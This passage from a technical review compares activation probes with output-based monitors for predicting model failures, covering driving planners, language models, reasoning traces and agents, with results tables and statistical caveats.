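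The activation probe used the planner's 512-number planning vector and reached an AUROC of 0.868. The monitor without activations reached 0.924 using 24 numbers: nine for the car's own motion, three for the driving command (such as a left turn), and twelve for the six points of the planned path. With the planning vector added, the monitor scored 0.917.

The baseline was this strong only because it combined inputs with outputs. The next table uses a slightly broader definition of failure that also counts planned collisions that the human driver's path would have avoided.

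| What the monitor reads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Car's motion and command | 0.753 |
| Planned path and command | 0.815 |
| Planning vector | 0.844 |
| Car's motion, planned path and command | 0.900 |
| All of these | 0.890 |

A study that compared the planning vector with only the planned path and command would have reported a gain from internal access. This would be unsurprising, because the planner computes the path from the vector, and by the data processing inequality the path cannot contain more information about failures than the vector does. But the inequality does not guarantee that the vector is as informative as a monitor that also reads the car's motion, because the vector may contain only part of the information about that motion.

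Overall, 31.37% of frames were failures. When the riskiest fifth of frames was removed, the failure rate among the rest was 20.00% if frames were ranked by risk using the planning vector, 17.05% using the 24 numbers and 17.61% using everything.

### Predicting an error from half of its definition

The comparison is partly circular, because the error is the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, and the 24-number monitor reads the planned path. Suppose the car is moving at 10 m/s on a straight road and the planned path has it moving at 8 m/s. Drivers usually keep their speed, so the monitor can predict that the human driver will continue at 10 m/s. At the six path points, half a second apart, the two paths would then differ by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 m, an average of 3.5 m, which counts as a failure.

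A real monitor can fairly use this trick, because the trick requires no knowledge of the future. But success with it is weak evidence that a monitor would catch failures that depend on something outside the 24 numbers, such as the position of a pedestrian. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with other definitions of failure.

| Failure | Planning vector | Motion, path and command | All |
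|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 m to the side of the human path | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final heading differs by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Planned path touches the road boundary, human path does not | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Planned path within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |

Measuring only sideways error removes the effect of speed differences, but that error is still defined using the planned path. Heading errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so the driving command alone had an AUROC of 0.795. Every monitor was close to chance among strongly curved paths, so the scores above 0.9 come mostly from distinguishing turns from straight driving.

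The last two rows are a stricter test, because their labels depend on the map or on the positions of other road users, which the 24-number monitor never receives. The planner's activations could contain that information. For boundary contact, the activations still did worse than the 24 numbers, and adding them to the 24 numbers brought no measurable gain. For distance to other road users, the two monitors were about equally mediocre, but they may catch different failures. The results do not include a combined monitor for this label, which could have been one of the most informative comparisons.

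The audit covers two networks, both built largely from transformer blocks, and scores each frame separately. It therefore gives little evidence about errors that build up in a compressed memory. Several feature summaries were averages over the whole scene, which could hide the trace of a small object, and the probes were deliberately simple. The drives were recordings, so the planner's mistakes never affected the camera images that followed.

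The researchers also did not construct cases where the output looked normal but something was wrong inside. Most of the failures they studied were ordinary inaccuracies. Internal access is most likely to help with hidden failures, but whether it does remains untested.

### How much of a probe's signal is output confidence

Probes may add so little because they mostly read the model's confidence, which is already in the output. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much of the probes' signal confidence accounts for in transformer language models. The probes predicted the model's loss on each token, which is the negative log-probability the model gave that token. On the smallest GPT-2 model, the probe's score and the loss had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.514.

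Carmichael then calculated a *partial correlation*, which measures how closely two quantities are related after removing the part of each that a third can predict. Let $p$ be the probe's score, $\ell$ the loss and $u$ the model's lack of confidence. With one control variable, the formula is

$$r_{p\ell\cdot u} = \frac{r_{p\ell} - r_{pu}\,r_{u\ell}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{pu}^2)(1-r_{u\ell}^2)}}$$

Suppose the probe has a correlation of 0.6 with the loss, lack of confidence has a correlation of 0.7 with the loss, and the probe and lack of confidence have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. Then

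$$r_{p\ell\cdot u} = \frac{0.6 - 0.8 \times 0.7}{\sqrt{(1-0.64)(1-0.49)}} = \frac{0.04}{0.43} \approx 0.09$$

Confidence explains 49% of the variation in the ranks of the losses, and adding the probe raises this to only 49.4%, although the probe alone predicts the losses almost as well as confidence does. If the probe's correlation with lack of confidence had been 0.5, its partial correlation with the losses, controlling for confidence, would have been 0.40.

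On GPT-2, controlling for confidence and the size of the activation vector reduced the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289, and also controlling for output entropy reduced it to 0.211. Across 14 models from six families, controlling for confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the probe's raw signal (range 43.8% to 75.8%).

Carmichael trained a small network to predict the loss from the final layer's activations, which the output head uses to compute the scores for every possible token. The prediction was meant to approximate what a customer could learn from those scores. After controlling for this prediction, confidence and vector size, a correlation of 0.140 remained on GPT-2. The middle of GPT-2 therefore contained some information that the small network did not recover from the final layer.

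The amount left over differed greatly between models.

| Model | Controlling for confidence and vector size | Also controlling for the final-layer prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.156 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.263 | 0.144 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | −0.002 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 0.031 |

Carmichael attributes the differences to the combination of architecture and training. The best evidence comes from Pythia, a family of models trained in nearly the same way. Three runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads scored about 0.10, while six other configurations scored between 0.21 and 0.38. The 1.4B model had a signal of 0.314 after 1,000 training steps and later lost it, although its predictions kept improving.

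The title's claim that architecture determines this signal is stronger than the evidence supports. No other Pythia model in the comparison has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the comparison can't separate the effect of layer count from that of head count. Learning rate and batch size also change with model size. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same layer count, head count and width, but very different results. An operator therefore can't assume that a probe that adds information on one model will do so on another.

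It is also unclear how useful the remaining signal is. On question-answering tasks, a probe trained on Wikipedia text caught about one in eight of the errors that a confidence monitor missed, while flagging 20% of cases. If the 20% refers to the probe's own flags, flagging the same number of cases at random would catch, on average, one in five of those errors.

### Wrong answers in long reasoning

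Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, decided in advance that a probe had to beat the best tested monitor that did not use activations by at least 0.05 AUROC, with an interval for the difference that excluded zero. They tested the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3, a transformer that writes out long reasoning before it answers, on hard mathematics problems.

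Their probe predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.81 on both the 4B and 8B models. A classifier using eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 on the 4B model and 0.77 on the 8B. The probe was reliably better, but by less than the required margin.

Adding the probe's score to the eleven features also improved the classifier, with an interval that excluded zero. This is one of the clearer cases of activations adding something to a working monitor. However, the eleven features come from the text alone, not from the model's token probabilities, so given Carmichael's results, output confidence might account for some of the gain.

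The researchers also examined what kind of failure had occurred. They generated new continuations from many points in each wrong solution and checked how often these reached the right answer. In some cases the problem was beyond the model's ability from the start, while in others the solution became unrecoverable partway through. A classifier using a sparse, much wider encoding of the activations distinguished these cases better than the best baseline, by 0.055 on the 8B model and 0.049 on the 4B model. Only the 8B result met the required margin, though the two results are nearly equal.

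Finding the step at which a solution became unrecoverable was harder. These steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through the solution on the 4B model and 75% on the 8B model, so the baseline was a rule that always places the step at the same fraction of the solution's length. On the 4B model, a probe trained to find the step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five probes beat it, but only under one of two training settings. On the 8B model, the one probe tested did worse than the rule with every training seed.

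Better data might change this result. The researchers located the steps using only 4 to 16 continuations at each point they checked, and for about half of the solutions, the activations stored for the final step came from an earlier step.

### Agents that fail at hard tasks

A probe can also predict failure by recognising a difficult task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can inflate AUROC for language-model agents, which work through a task in many steps.

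In one example, an agent tried two programming tasks ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.50, because all ten runs get the same score. The predictor might help someone decide which task to attempt, but not which run to stop.

With many tasks, almost every pair of a failed and a successful run comes from two different tasks. If $w$ is the share of pairs from the same task, then

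$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{between}}$$

For one set of 5,000 runs, $w$ was 0.00068, so raising the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to 1 would raise the pooled AUROC by only about 0.0003. On another set of runs, a predictor given only each agent's failure rate on each task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 and a within-task AUROC of 0.500.

One study tested linear probes on two open transformer models that had each attempted the same 500 programming tasks ten times. The probes read activations from four layers after one, three, five and ten turns. Among attempts at the same task, their average AUROC was 0.509 on one model and 0.513 on the other. Only one configuration was significantly above chance, at 0.551. For one of the models, a baseline that used only the token and turn counts so far had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe, by 0.029 to 0.093. This baseline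 was also at chance among attempts at the same task.

The experiment on that model was large enough to rule out an AUROC of about 0.554 or higher, but not a weaker signal such as 0.53. The probes also stopped at turn ten. Monitors based on the agents' visible behaviour did better later in the runs, reaching 0.656 within tasks when given complete runs. That is still well below what an operator needs to save computation by stopping bad runs. In simulations with the same model's recorded runs, stopping after five turns began to help only at an AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget.

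The same problem could affect robot monitors tested on a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Holding out whole tasks, as *SAFE* did, prevents the probe from memorising them, but the probe can still recognise a new task as difficult. To rule this out, an investigator has to compare failures and successes within each task.

### Physics problems with irrelevant details

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, studied a weakness that a single output does not show. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of an object with a mass of 2 kg and a speed of 6 m/s, and also gives the laboratory's floor area as 10 m². Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a transformer, gives the correct answer of 36 J whatever the floor area. But when the area rises to 80 m², the probability it assigns to that answer falls to about a third of what it was.

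The researchers wrote four versions of each problem, differing only in an irrelevant detail. They called the model sensitive to a problem if the log-probability of the correct answer fell by at least 0.5 from the first version to any other. A probe on activations from the end of the question then had to predict this sensitivity before the model answered. They compared it with eight predictors that used no activations. The results for 135 problems include these:

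| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 0.760 |
| Classifier on output entropy | 0.727 |
| Combination of nine measures, including entropy | 0.705 |
| Comparing the outputs for two versions | 0.668 |
| Words of the question | 0.651 |
| Written reasoning | 0.599 |
| Another language model as judge | 0.480 |

Most of the alternatives did clearly worse than the probe, but output entropy came close, with a difference of 0.033 (interval −0.074 to 0.141). Because interval width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, confirming a difference this small would take about 1,400 problems. When both alarms had a 10% false-positive rate, entropy missed 64.3% of sensitive problems and the probe missed 71.4%, but the probe's probabilities were slightly more accurate overall.

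Adding activations to the combination of nine measures raised its AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772. The interval for this gain of 0.067 runs from −0.001 to 0.137, so it narrowly includes zero. The nine measures combined were also weaker than entropy alone, although entropy was one of them. The gain over entropy alone, the strongest of the eight predictors, is 0.045.

Two further results suggest that the probe partly recognises types of problem. On 15 new problems, it scored 0.820 overall but only 0.667 and 0.688 within the two kinds of irrelevant detail, though these groups are very small. When Mishra and colleagues held out whole areas of physics, the probe's AUROC was 0.750, which was statistically indistinguishable from the results with shuffled labels.

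### Earlier comparisons with softmax outputs

An earlier paper, *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019), compared ways to detect that a batch of images came from a different distribution than the training data. Each method reduced every image to a few numbers and tested whether the distribution of those numbers had changed. A trained classifier's softmax outputs worked best overall, ahead of methods such as principal components and autoencoders. The study shows that outputs can summarise the input well, but it leaves open whether hidden activations would add anything, because the alternatives summarised the images rather than the classifier's hidden layers. It also tested for changes in the data rather than failures of the model.

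*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (2022) compared how well confidence scores detect failures across several datasets and kinds of distribution shift. Plain softmax confidence worked best overall, ahead of scores that needed specially trained networks.

CANARY later improved on that confidence in almost every case, but only slightly. Research overall has moved from replacing the output score to supplementing it, which is more relevant to an operator who already has the outputs.

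### Where activations have helped

Activations have helped most clearly when the baseline used only a small part of the output. CANARY and *Legible Failures* beat a single confidence value, Subhnil and colleagues beat text features that did not include token probabilities, and the OpenVLA probe beat a measure of disagreement between actions.

Activations may also help when a model fails to use information it holds, or when the product logs too little of its input to replay, though none of the comparisons above tested incomplete logs. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a deployed GRU or LSTM that fails while its outputs stay normal.

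For a voice activity detector, an investigator could run one as follows:

1. Define a failure from the recording, such as a caller speaking for half a second without being detected. Include failures during which the exposed probability looked normal.
2. Divide the recordings into training and test sets by whole calls, with no speaker in both.
3. Build the best monitor possible from the audio, the raw probability and its recent history, and the time since the last reset.
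4. Add the recurrent state to that monitor, with the same classifier and training procedure. Also try combining the scores of two separate monitors.
5. Repeat the training with several random seeds, and bootstrap the difference over whole calls.
6. Compare failures with non-failures from the same noise conditions and at similar times since the last reset.
7. Choose the smallest worthwhile gain before looking at the results, and measure it as extra failures caught at the false-alarm rate the product can tolerate.
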